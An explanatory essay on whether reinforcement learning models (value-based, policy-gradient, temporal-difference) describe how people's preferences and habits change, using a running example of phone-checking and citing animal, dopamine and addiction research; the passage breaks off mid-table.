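# Reinforcement learning as a model of how people's preferences and habits change

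## What preferences, habits, rewards, values and policies are

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent (an animal, a person or a computer program) changes its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. The idea came from experiments on animals around the turn of the twentieth century. In the late 1980s, researchers combined it with the mathematics of optimal control to form a branch of computer science. Psychologists and neuroscientists now use its equations to describe how people learn from the results of their choices. Most of their evidence comes from short laboratory tasks. It is harder to say whether the same equations also describe how people's wants and behaviour change over months and years, and the answer depends partly on what "want" means.

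Suppose Ruth looked at her phone a few times a day last winter and now looks at it every few minutes. Her friends say that her preferences have changed, which could mean any of three things. Her estimate of what the phone brings may have changed, perhaps because a group chat has become lively and she now expects a message whenever she looks, though she enjoys the same things as before. Her tendency to reach for the phone may have changed, so that she does it whenever she is bored, with no expectation about what she will find, because reaching for it was often rewarded in the past. Or what she finds rewarding may have changed, so that approval from strangers, which didn't matter to her in winter, now does.

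Each of these changes would lead Ruth to check her phone more, but they would respond differently to a remedy. If she overestimates how rewarding her phone will be, an accurate forecast of what she will find there would correct the estimate. The same forecast might not weaken a tendency to check. If she has come to care about strangers' approval, it would not address the change, since her own forecast may already be right.

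### The parts of a model

A *state* is the situation an agent is in, as far as the agent can tell. Ruth's state might be standing in a queue with nothing to do. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as looking at her phone or leaving it alone. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, Ruth's policy might include looking at her phone with probability 0.8 when she is in a queue. The policy alone determines how an agent behaves. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) liken a policy to what psychologists call a set of stimulus–response associations.

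*Reward* is the signal that drives learning, which a model represents as a single number. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome. A designer writes this rule for a computer program, but nobody writes it for a person. For people, "reward" stands for whatever plays the same role, which need not be pleasure or money. Sutton and Barto loosely compare reward to pleasure and pain, but they locate it inside the animal's brain and doubt that any brain has one master reward signal. They treat the single number as an abstraction over many neural signals. So a modeller who assigns a reward of 1 to an observed message is assuming that number.

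*Value* is an estimate of the reward that an option or situation will bring, including reward that arrives later. In the general case it estimates the expected sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward that comes at once, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Unlocking a phone gives Ruth nothing in itself. If a message worth 1 reliably follows one step later, and γ is 0.9, then unlocking has a reward of 0 and a value of 0.9.

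A *preference* is a ranking, so Ruth prefers looking to waiting if she ranks looking higher. The friends' remark is ambiguous because preferences are not a separate part of the model. Her ranking could have changed because of a change in the learned values, the policy or the reward function.

### From puzzle boxes to prediction errors

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats into enclosures with trick latches. The cats explored until the door opened, and after repeated trials they opened it quickly without exploring first. In 1911 Thorndike stated the law of effect, which holds that responses followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. *Thorndike's Law 2.0* separates what the animal learns (a link between a situation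 and a response) from how it learns it (a good outcome strengthens the link). Neither part requires the animal to expect an outcome.

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) presents an influential modern version of the law of effect, in which the animal estimates the average reward of each action and favours actions with higher estimates. This forecast of reward is a substantive addition to Thorndike's wording, and much of the later argument between value-based and policy-based models is about whether it is needed.

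Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller expressed the law mathematically in 1955 as a rule that raises the probability of an action after positive reinforcement. Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, describe how economists extended this rule. Bush and Mosteller allowed only two kinds of outcome, positive and negative. In 1973, John Cross made the increase proportional to the reward, and in 1998, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth gave each option a "propensity" that rewards raise and that sets the choice probabilities. These rules stay close to Thorndike's law, since reward acts on the tendency to respond.

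Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner took a different route in 1972, because of a puzzle about prediction. Suppose a tone has come before food often enough that an animal responds to the tone. An experimenter now adds a light, so that tone and light together precede the food. When the light later appears alone, the animal barely responds to it, although food followed the light every time. Psychologists call this blocking. In the Rescorla–Wagner model an animal learns only to the extent that events surprise it, and the change in the light's predictive strength V is

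change in V(light) = α(R − [V(tone) + V(light)])

where R is the strength of prediction that the food can support and α sets the speed of learning. If R is 1 and the tone already has a strength of 1, the bracket leaves no surprise and the light gains nothing. The difference between what arrives and what the animal expected is the *prediction error*, which neuroscientists later linked to the chemical messenger dopamine. Blocking itself may be less dependable than its fame suggests: *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions researchers who had difficulty replicating it in rats.

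Rescorla and Wagner modelled what an animal predicts but did not specify how a prediction turns into behaviour, so a modeller who wants to describe choices has to add a second equation.

### Learning by updating a value

Write Q for the learned value of an option and r for the reward it has just brought. The update is

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The bracket is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the old estimate. Suppose Ruth starts with Q = 0 for looking at her phone, α is 0.2, and three looks in a row each bring a reward of 1. The first error is 1, so Q rises to 0.2. The second error is 0.8, so Q rises by 0.16 to 0.36. The third error is 0.64, so Q rises to 0.488. The steps shrink as the reward becomes less surprising. Q is also a weighted sum of her past rewards, with a weight of 0.2 on the latest look, 0.16 on the one before and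 0.128 on the first. As she keeps looking, the weight on each old reward shrinks but never reaches zero.

The usual choice rule is the *softmax*, which turns a difference in values into a probability:

P(look) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(look) − Q(wait)]))

If waiting has never brought any reward, its value is still 0. With β = 3, Ruth looks with probability 0.5 before she has learned anything, and with probability of about 0.81 after three rewarded looks. A fourth look that brings nothing would lower Q to 0.39 and the probability to 0.76. These changes come only from her estimate of the value of looking, since a message is worth 1 to her throughout.

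The parameter β controls how strongly the difference in values governs the choice. With β = 1, the same three rewards would raise Ruth's choice probability only to 0.62. Researchers estimate α and β by finding the numbers that best reproduce a person's sequence of choices, then give them psychological names that are less precise than the equations. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* describes β as capturing decision noise, while *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* treats it as a person's sensitivity to value. A low estimate of β could mean that Ruth chooses carelessly, or that she chooses carefully for reasons the model omits.

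### Learning without a stored value

Behaviour can also change with no estimate of what each option brings. Give each action a tendency H, and let the softmax work on tendencies in place of values:

P(look) = exp(H(look)) / [exp(H(look)) + exp(H(wait))]

After each choice, the simplest *policy-gradient* rule adjusts both tendencies:

H(chosen) ← H(chosen) + α(r − r̄)(1 − P(chosen))

H(other) ← H(other) − α(r − r̄)P(other)

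Here r̄ is a baseline, usually the average of all earlier rewards, whatever action produced them. Suppose Ruth starts with both tendencies at 0, so she looks half the time. This time she looks and finds a message, which brings a reward of 1. She has had no earlier rewards, so r̄ is taken as 0. With α = 0.2, her tendency to look rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1 and her tendency to wait falls by 0.1. The probability of looking goes from 0.5 to about 0.55. The reward changes her behaviour even though the model stores no estimate of the value of looking.

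The reason for the factors in P comes out if one averages over what Ruth might do. Write P for her probability of looking, and q(look) and q(wait) for the true average rewards of the two actions. With probability P she looks, and her tendency to look then moves on average by α(q(look) − r̄)(1 − P). With probability 1 − P she waits, and the same tendency moves by −α(q(wait) − r̄)P. Weighting each movement by its probability and adding gives

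αP(1 − P)[q(look) − q(wait)]

The baseline cancels out, leaving α times the slope of her average reward with respect to her tendency to look. On average, then, the rule moves her tendencies in the direction that increases her average reward, though any single step may go the wrong way. The baseline still affects the individual steps. If r̄ is a running average, a second reward of 1 leaves Ruth's tendencies unchanged, because 1 is now the average. With the baseline fixed at 0, the second reward would move her to 0.59.

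Sutton and Barto call the H numbers "preferences", which can be confusing, but they add that such a number "has no interpretation in terms of reward". A tendency is only stronger or weaker than the others, so adding 1,000 to all of them changes no probability. Adding 1,000 to every Q would change no softmax probability either, but each Q is an estimate, and all of them would become badly wrong.

A learner can use value without storing it. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) point out in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that a policy-gradient learner still needs some measure of how successful an action was, and that this measure is an estimate of value. The learner uses the estimate for the update and then discards it. In a *bandit task*, a person repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards, and a choice has no effect on later situations. The reward just received can serve as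 the measure in such a task, because expected reward and value are the same. Ruth's example is a bandit task, as are many experiments.

### Planning, habit and the devaluation test

Both rules so far are *model-free*, meaning they learn from past reward alone. A *model-based* learner also learns which actions lead to which outcomes, and uses this knowledge to plan. Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a rat in a maze. A left turn and then a right leads to a reward of 4, two lefts to 0, a right and then a left to 2, and two rights to 3. An experienced rat of either kind goes left, then right. An experimenter then places the rat directly in the box that held 4, where it finds only 1. A model-based rat can combine this with what it knows about the maze and take the two right turns on its next run, whereas a model-free rat has to walk the old route again, possibly many times, before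 its stored values or tendencies change enough for it to switch.

Psychologists use this logic to define a habit as an action that a situation triggers and that persists when the agent no longer wants its outcome, whereas in everyday speech a habit is anything a person does often. They test for habits in this narrower sense with *outcome devaluation*. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected one group with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third session the injected rats ate none of the pellets. A day later the researchers put the lever back but disconnected it from the dispenser, so that pressing it could not teach the rats anything new about the pellets. The injected rats pressed less than the others from the start, although they had never felt sick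 after pressing. Their pressing depended on what they now thought of the pellets, so it was not a habit.

Adams repeated the procedure in 1982 with different amounts of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after the devaluation, while those that had made 500 pressed about as much as before, or if anything more vigorously. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned planned behavior into a habit, though not every psychologist accepts the planning account.

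Even on that reading, the test only distinguishes model-free from model-based control. A rat that stores the value of pressing and a rat that stores only a tendency to press will both keep pressing after the pellets are devalued, so persistence can't show whether the law of effect works through estimates of value.

Gershman and colleagues cite work on virtual mazes in which most people, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available. They also cite experiments in which people chose in a more model-free way when they had to hold other material in memory. These results fit the findings in rats, but missing a shortcut is a weaker sign of habit than pursuing something one no longer wants. A stricter test for Ruth would be whether she still looks at the group chat in queues after a quarrel there makes her not want to read it. If she stops at once,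 she was planning, but if she still reaches for her phone, looking has become a habit, regardless of how often she does it.

### Changes of belief and changes of taste

Philosophers divide preference changes by what the preference rests on. In *belief-driven change*, a preference changes because a belief it rests on changes. A man who wants to arrive early prefers the bus to the tram because he believes the bus is faster. When he learns that the tram is faster, he comes to prefer the tram, though he still wants to arrive early. A preference is *fundamental* if it does not rest on a further preference together with a belief, and a change in such a preference is *fundamental preference change*. Information can cause this kind of change without justifying it. For example, a telephone call from a doctor may leave someone indifferent to the career she cared about most, even though her indifference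 does not follow from the news.

Some economists have denied that explaining people's choices ever requires a fundamental change in tastes. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, the same for everyone, can account for supposed counterexamples such as addiction. They describe a heroin user as having an unchanging taste for a commodity, "euphoria", which heroin helps to produce. Past use means that more heroin is needed to produce the same euphoria, and because the user is willing to give up little euphoria in response, he takes more and more heroin. A similar account of Ruth would give her a constant taste for social standing and make the phone an increasingly necessary means to it. Assuming stable tastes is a useful discipline, because "her tastes changed" can explain any choice after the fact. But a commodity that can't be observed can explain nearly as much, and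 a stable-taste model that fits someone's choices does not show that her tastes were stable.

The learning models fit this distinction only roughly. When Q rises and the reward function stays fixed, the change resembles a belief-driven one, because Ruth has a new estimate of what looking brings but still cares about the same things. But a learned value may affect what she does without being a belief she could state or would defend. A change in the reward function is the closest match to fundamental change. The policy-gradient step from 0.5 to 0.55 fits neither description, because it doesn't change Ruth's estimates of the options or what she cares about.

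Whether that step counts as preference change depends on how we define a preference. Many economists treat preferences as a summary of choices, so for them the step counts, as would anything else that made Ruth look more often. On the rival view, a preference is a mental state that causes and explains choices, so Ruth's behaviour could have changed without her preferences changing.

### Three claims in one phrase

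"Reward-maximising" can describe a learning rule, the behaviour that results from it, or a person's aim. A rule is reward-maximising if its steps tend towards more reward, as policy-gradient steps do on average. Behaviour is reward-maximising if it collects as much reward as the situation allows. A person has reward as an aim if she acts in order to get it. Writers easily confuse these three senses, but none of them implies another.

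A learning rule driven by reward can settle on poor behaviour. Fox and Loewenstein note that outside bandit tasks a policy-gradient rule has to credit an action with all the reward that follows it, and that crediting only the immediate reward will in general lead to an inferior policy. Suppose Ruth gets a reward of 1 each time she looks at her phone, but loses 2 that evening for each look, when her work is late. A rule that credits looking with only the immediate reward will strengthen it, even though each look leaves her worse off by 1. Habits can also lead to poor behaviour. Gershman and colleagues describe them as leading towards reward-maximising behaviour provided that the agent has enough experience and the environment does not suddenly change, and a devaluation test breaks the second condition.

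An individual can also behave well without such a rule. Sutton and Barto observe that evolution can produce skilled organisms that learn nothing in their lifetimes, and a person who takes sound advice may choose well on the first attempt.

Neither update rule contains an aim. The textbook description of an agent whose sole objective is to maximise total reward states the problem a designer wants solved. For models of animals and people, Fox and Loewenstein class this objective as a normative assumption added to the descriptive parts. The updates are calculated the same way whatever the learner wants. Ruth may want above all to be rid of the phone, even as each message makes her more likely to look at it again.

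## The view that preferences are learned estimates of reward

On the value-based view, Ruth prefers looking at her phone to leaving it alone because looking has brought her more reward. Her preference is a learned estimate of reward, and it changes with her experience even if what rewards her stays the same. Two people with identical reward functions could therefore grow up wanting quite different things.

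The best argument for the view is that an animal that learns which situations lead to reward can cope with surroundings none of its ancestors met. Evolution can make hunger and pain unpleasant, but it can't specify in advance which streets, foods or people will turn out well. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) builds on this argument and addresses the difficulty that people enjoy play that brings them no other reward. Satinder Singh and colleagues simulated agents that could do nothing to raise their fitness during the first half of their lives. The best reward function for these agents rewarded them for practising simple actions they would need later. A fixed reward function can therefore include play, and learning can account for the variety in what people come to want.

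The view also explains how someone can want a thing that does her little good, since an estimate can be wrong.

### How a cue comes to be wanted

The update rule for Q works when an action brings its reward at once. But Ruth reaches for her phone when it buzzes, and the buzz itself brings nothing. *Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton and Barto introduced to psychology in the early 1980s, explains how the buzz acquires value. The value of a situation should equal the reward there plus the discounted value of the situation that comes next. When it doesn't, the gap is a prediction error

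δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

and the learner adds a fraction α of this error to V(now). The learner can make the correction at every step, without waiting to see how the whole sequence turns out.

Suppose Ruth hears her phone buzz, unlocks it and reads a message that brings a reward of 1. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The first time, only reading produces an error, so only reading gains value. The second time, unlocking also gains value because it leads to reading, which already has some. The buzz first gains value the third time.

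| | Value of the buzz | Value of unlocking | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 message | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After 2 messages | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After 3 messages | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many messages | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

By the end, Ruth fully expects the message, so it causes no error, but the buzz still does because she has no cue that it is coming. If the moment before a buzz has a value near 0, the error when the buzz comes is 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. That error can raise the value of whatever came before, so the buzz works as a reward in its own right, and Ruth might learn to keep the volume up. People could come to want money or praise in the same way, because of what has followed it in the past.

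A cue paired with a reward can become rewarding to rats on its own. Samaha, Minogianis and Nachar (2011), in *Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections*, let rats poke their noses into a hole for cocaine and showed them a visual cue with each infusion. The rats then had one lever that produced only the cue and another that did nothing. They pressed the cue lever more than the other after 24 cocaine sessions, but not after 3. Money is a less clear case because people also know what it buys and may want it for that reason.

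Values depend on the learner's policy as well as on the surroundings. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, simulates an agent walking beside a cliff, where falling gives a reward of −100 and reaching the goal gives 50. Squares near the edge have a low value if the agent moves at random, because it often falls, and a high value if it walks straight to the goal. Likewise, a person may come to like parties once she has learned how to talk to strangers, even though the parties themselves haven't changed.

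### Dopamine as a prediction error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, found the same pattern of errors when recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys. A small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and a drop of juice followed. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired just after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

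Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the core result as probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, citing replications across tasks, species and recording methods. Experiments that manipulate dopamine neurons also support it. In 2013 Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate these neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about a cue that blocking would normally have prevented them from learning about. Other researchers found that briefly silencing the neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

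Researchers now disagree about whether dopamine signals only errors in predicted value. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size, and that dopamine can support learning without any reward. Dopamine also rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the standard theory predicts no error in that case. A temporal-difference model can reproduce this rise if value climbs steeply enough near the goal. But *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports that the rise depends on the interval between trials, which does not follow from any obvious principle of the theory.

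Another problem for the temporal-difference account is the order in which dopamine signals appear. An animal that expects juice after a cue should also be disappointed when no juice comes, so the dip at a missing reward should develop with the response to the cue or before it. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), the cue response emerged after about 25 trials with an omitted reward, and the dip only after about 107. This result better fits a rival theory, ANCCR. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises it, an animal looks back from a reward to identify its cause, and dopamine signals the causal link it finds. A modified temporal-difference model that learns the timing of a reward late might also fit. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving to a new framework that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference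 account or abandon it.

If dopamine doesn't carry a prediction error, preferences could still be learned estimates of reward, because people might learn values from errors carried by another signal. But the theory would have less independent support, and evidence from choices would matter more. Even if dopamine does carry a prediction error, the error might train action tendencies directly instead of stored values.

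### Stored values and planned values

A stored value is quick to use but can go out of date. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain runs model-free and model-based learning side by side, and that whichever has the less uncertain estimate takes control. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), propose instead that people plan when the expected gain outweighs the mental effort. Under either proposal, Ruth can have two estimates at once. Months of lively chat may have left her with a high stored value for looking, even though she can realize with a moment's thought that her friends are asleep.

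The *two-step task* is designed to separate the two kinds of estimate. In one version, a participant chooses between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. There the participant chooses between two aliens, each of which gives treasure with a probability that drifts between 25 and 75 per cent. Suppose ship A makes a rare flight to ship B's usual planet, and the chosen alien gives treasure. A model-free learner credits ship A and chooses it again, whereas a model-based learner switches to ship B because that ship is more likely to return to that planet.

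People's behaviour is partly model-free and partly model-based. A reward makes them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever kind of flight they had, but they also take account of rare flights as a planner would. Kool and colleagues cite a study in which magnetic stimulation of a frontal brain region made people less model-based, and another in which children showed almost no model-based control. Model-free behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake, since agents that planned more did not earn more in simulations of the original task.

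Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine suggested that the seemingly model-free choices come from planning. People tying their shoes don't evaluate each movement, and a participant might likewise choose "left, then left" as a single sequence and carry it out without attending to the planet in between. In the original task, the last screen showed only whether the participant had won. A participant who chose this way would learn that the sequence had led to a win and repeat it, even after a rare flight. This would look like model-free learning, although the participant was choosing among sequences by planning.

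Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, changed the task so that the two explanations made different predictions. Outcomes now ranged from −5 to 5 points, and the last screen showed which second-stage option had produced them. A planner that chose both actions as a package could see where a reward had come from and pick the first action most likely to lead back there. Among the 96 people in the analysis, a higher reward still made repeating the first choice more likely overall, which planning with packages would not produce in this version. The kind of transition also affected people's choices, as it would affect a planner's. In the fitted model, model-free values had a weight of 56 per cent on average. Participants also used packages. After a reward, they tended to repeat both choices together, and did so faster, even when the intermediate screen had changed.

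In a second experiment, both first choices had the same 20 per cent chance of leading to a special red screen. The result there was no guide to which first choice was better, so a planner should have ignored it. But the more points the 197 people in the analysis had won on the red screen, the more likely they were to repeat the first choice that had preceded it. Their choices of packages, however, followed the pattern expected of a planner.

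These results make it hard to explain all the model-free behaviour as packaged actions, but people might have planned using mistaken beliefs about the task. If participants think the choice that just led to the red screen will probably lead there again, they have a reason to repeat it after a win. Morris and Cushman tried to prevent this by stressing the true odds, and they excluded 84 people for doubting either those odds or the equal payoffs on the red screen. They acknowledge that such beliefs may have remained. The task also does not show that people store values, because a learner with only action tendencies would also repeat a rewarded first choice.

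### Sotala's definition of human values

Sotala extends the value-based view from simple choices, such as choosing a spaceship, to values such as friendship and independence, in a paper written to help designers of AI systems that would learn what people value. Sotala considered the standard economic notion of preference inadequate for this purpose because it describes which option a person picks without explaining how her preferences might change or extend to new situations. Sotala defines human values as concepts "which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". These concepts encode the brain's value function, at least partly through *affect*, the good or bad feeling that comes with thinking of them.

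Suppose a child has enjoyed building a den, choosing her own clothes and walking home alone. These situations look different, but a learner that groups situations by the reward they lead to would place them together. She could form a concept of independence, feel warmly towards it, and apply it at eighteen when she first chooses a job. Sotala points to a program that learned to play Atari games, whose network represented visually different screens similarly if it expected similar future rewards from them.

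On this account, values change when new rewards or penalties alter the feeling attached to a concept, and the change spreads to related concepts. Sotala gives the example of a person who fears snakes and turns down a trip to the zoo, then grows anxious about situations where someone might suggest the zoo, and later about whatever leads to those situations. The fear moves backwards, just as value moved from Ruth's message to the buzz. Feelings also depend on bodily state. Rats normally dislike intense salt, but when they are short of salt they want it, even if they have never tasted it in that state. Simple model-free learning would not predict this, because the rats have had no rewarding experience of salt to learn from.

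Sotala counts food, pain, emotions and moral intuitions as rewards, and perhaps also needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. This breadth lets the theory cover abstract values but also makes it hard to refute. If a critic finds a value with no history of reward, a defender can always reply that some unnoticed feeling supplied the reward. Sotala concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

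People can also want something without liking it, or the reverse. Sotala focuses on liking, reasoning that what people want without liking may be closer to compulsion than to value. That is a reasonable choice for deciding which values matter, but a theory of how preferences change also has to explain compulsions.

### Addiction as a test

A. David Redish offered such an explanation in 2004. Ordinary learning stops when the estimate matches the reward, because the error is then zero. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, through its chemistry. If dopamine carries the error, the brain receives a signal that things have gone better than expected after every dose, however well it predicted the dose. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, expresses this by adding a surge D to the error:

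δ = max(γ[r + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D)

The second term inside the brackets keeps the error from ever falling below D. In the simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge, D, of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.2, each dose would add at least 0.005 to the value of the situation that led to it, so 200 doses would add at least 1. Early use depends mostly on the ordinary reward, but the surges accumulate, so the value of drug-taking keeps growing even though the drug is no more rewarding than before.

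Redish's model describes precisely how experience can create a preference that doesn't serve the person who has it. It differs from the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users maximise their actual expected benefit over time. Redish's simulated users still respond to price and to alternatives, but less and less as their use continues. In one simulation, rising cost reduced drug choices about half as steeply as it reduced choices of natural rewards. The model therefore predicts that vouchers for staying off a drug will work best early in a person's use. It also predicts that experienced users will have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug itself. Phillips and colleagues had already observed both in rats trained with cocaine.

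The riskiest prediction is that blocking should fail. Cocaine should always cause a prediction error, so an animal should learn about an added cue even when an earlier cue already predicts the drug. The evidence is mixed and, overall, unfavourable. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested the idea with nicotine in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* and report that blocking was absent in a subgroup of high-responders. But *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) treats blocking with drugs as an established effect that a model of addiction has to reproduce.

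A second difficulty is that punishment, such as a painful shock delivered with the drug, could never lower the value of taking it, even on the first day, because the error can't fall below D. In animal experiments, however, indifference to such harm develops only after prolonged use. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy* keeps the idea of learned values but spreads them over several levels of control. Abstract evaluation governs early use and responds to harm, while a lower-level preference for the drug builds up and later takes over.

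There is also reason to doubt that a drug's value grows as large as the model implies. Rats will work very hard for cocaine, but *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (2010) found that this effort was a misleading measure of cocaine's value, because cocaine is a stimulant and doses in quick succession make a rat more active. When the researchers made 23 other rats wait ten minutes after each reward, the amount of work they would do for cocaine fell to about the level for sweetened water.

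Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values truly grow without limit, and showed that the model behaves similarly if dopamine becomes 1 per cent less effective with each dose, which keeps all values finite. Even with this change, the model predicts that blocking will fail, because learning can never cancel the dopamine surge.

### What should happen when reward stops

If preferences are estimates of reward, they should fade when the reward stops. With a learning rate of 0.2, Ruth's three rewarded looks at her phone brought Q, the value of looking, to 0.488. Each unrewarded look then reduces Q by a fifth, so after ten of them it is about 0.05. But Q does not decay with time alone. If she instead puts the phone in a drawer for a month, she has no prediction errors, and Q is still 0.488 when she takes the phone out.

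Temporal-difference learning also predicts the order in which cues and actions lose their appeal. Suppose the buzz, unlocking and reading have reached their final values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the buzz then stops leading to anything of interest. Reading loses value first, then unlocking, then the buzz. With the earlier learning rate of 0.5, the buzz keeps its full value through two empty screens and falls only to 0.71 at the third. For a while Ruth would still be drawn to the buzz, even though what it usually led to had already lost much of its appeal. A planner who learned that the chat had closed could lose interest in the buzz at once.

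Psychologists call the weakening of a response after reward stops *extinction*, and simple decay describes it badly. Redish points out that an extinguished response can return, which shouldn't happen if the old value has gone. He also notes that dopamine neurons respond much less strongly to a missing reward than to an unexpected one, so people may learn less from disappointment than from success. He suggests letting the learner distinguish a new situation in which the reward doesn't come. The old value would then stay attached to the old situation and could return with it. For example, a former smoker might have no wish to smoke at home but want a cigarette when she enters the bar where she used to smoke.

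A cue can also lose its effect on behavior while reward still follows it, if the same reward starts to arrive without the cue. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more than rewards announced by a second cue, and took this as evidence that animals learn by predicting forward from cues to rewards. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues that the animals may have treated the two cues as equivalent, which would protect the response to the first cue even if animals learn by looking back from rewards to their causes.

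Values that outlast their original reward are harder for this view to explain. Sotala distinguishes instrumental values, which lose their appeal once they no longer lead to the original reward, from intrinsic values, which people keep after that link is gone. A woman who first worked hard for her parents' praise may still value hard work long after they have died. The temporal-difference equations have no separate class of intrinsic values. If work stopped bringing any reward, each further day of it would lower its estimated value. She may still get some other reward from it, such as pride, which would be consistent with the view. Otherwise, either working has itself become rewarding to her, which is a change in her reward function, or she keeps working without any estimate of the reward it will bring.

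## The view that reward shapes action tendencies directly

The policy-based view easily explains why a woman might keep working hard long after her parents stopped praising her for it, which is harder to explain if every preference is an estimate of reward. The praise strengthened her tendency to work, and that tendency can continue without any forecast of reward. Under the policy-gradient rule, it would weaken for a while after the praise stopped, because each day brought less reward than her running average. Once that average had fallen to zero, a day without praise would be no worse than usual, and whatever remained of the tendency would stay.

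Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) make the general case for this view in *Value-free reinforcement learning*. They review behavioural and neural findings that they think policy-gradient models explain more simply than value-based ones, and they propose policy optimisation as a minimal model of how animals and people learn from the results of their actions.

A researcher fitting a value-based model sees only choices and has to infer both the values behind them and β, the parameter that turns those values into choices. In a policy-based model, reward directly changes the tendencies that produce choices, so the researcher has less to infer.

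The two learners also respond differently to long practice. Suppose Ruth has two cafés near work, and a visit brings a reward of 1.0 at one and 0.9 at the other. If she is a value-based learner who has learned both values exactly, and β is 3, she goes to the better café with probability 0.57, and further visits won't change that. If she is a policy-based learner, that probability keeps rising, on average, towards 1 for as long as she sometimes visits the other café. A modeller could get the same result from the value-based learner by letting β rise with practice, but this requires another assumption.

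Policy learning also suits situations with too many possible actions to list. Someone learning to throw darts can vary the angle and speed of release continuously, so she can't store a value for every possible throw. She can instead store one favoured throw and shift it a little towards any attempt that goes better than usual.

### Doubts about a common scale of worth

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not compute values at all in many of the choices that researchers study. They dispute the idea that the brain assigns each good a value on a single scale, which would let it compare oranges with hours of free time. This notion of value is narrower than learned value in the sense of expected future reward, but an estimate that adds up different kinds of reward seems to need such a scale.

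Many everyday choices don't require a common scale of value. A thirsty person offered an orange or a car takes the orange, and a person with somewhere to go takes the car, without either having to work out what an orange is worth. When two options are close, people often behave as if they had no common scale. Hayden and Niv give the example of shoppers who deliberate over brands of tuna for so long that their time is worth more than the money they could save. In laboratory studies that let people choose which facts to uncover, they tend to compare options one attribute at a time, without first adding up all the attributes of each option. Some simple rules of this kind lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if all three are ranked on a single scale.

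The evidence from brain recordings is also less clear than it first appeared. Many neuroscientists believe that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, computes the value of goods. When Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz recorded from it in monkeys in 1999, neurons responded weakly to an option that appeared with a better one and strongly to the same option when it appeared with a worse one. The neurons might be signalling value but adjusting their limited range of firing to the available options. Hayden and Niv think a simpler explanation is that the neurons signal which option the monkey prefers. As a stricter test, they suggest showing a monkey two pictures that each predict 0.1 millilitres of juice and checking whether the neurons respond as they do to one picture that predicts 0.2 millilitres. They knew of nobody who had tried this.

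These arguments make it unsafe to assume that a choice reveals a stored value. They give less support to policy learning in particular, because someone who compares options attribute by attribute may be using neither stored values nor trained tendencies. Situations in which a value learner and a policy learner would choose differently provide better evidence.

### A choice that separates the two learners

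Suppose a person learns about four options in two separate pairs. Option A gives an average reward of 0.9 and always appears beside an option that gives 1.0. Option B gives 0.2 and always appears beside one that gives 0.1. A value-based learner comes to estimate all four rewards accurately, while a policy-based learner comes to avoid A and take B. With a learning rate of 0.2 and all tendencies starting at 0, the average policy-gradient step would bring the policy-based learner to the tendencies below after about 280 choices in each pair.

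| | Average reward | Reward of the option beside it | Learned value | Learned tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1 |
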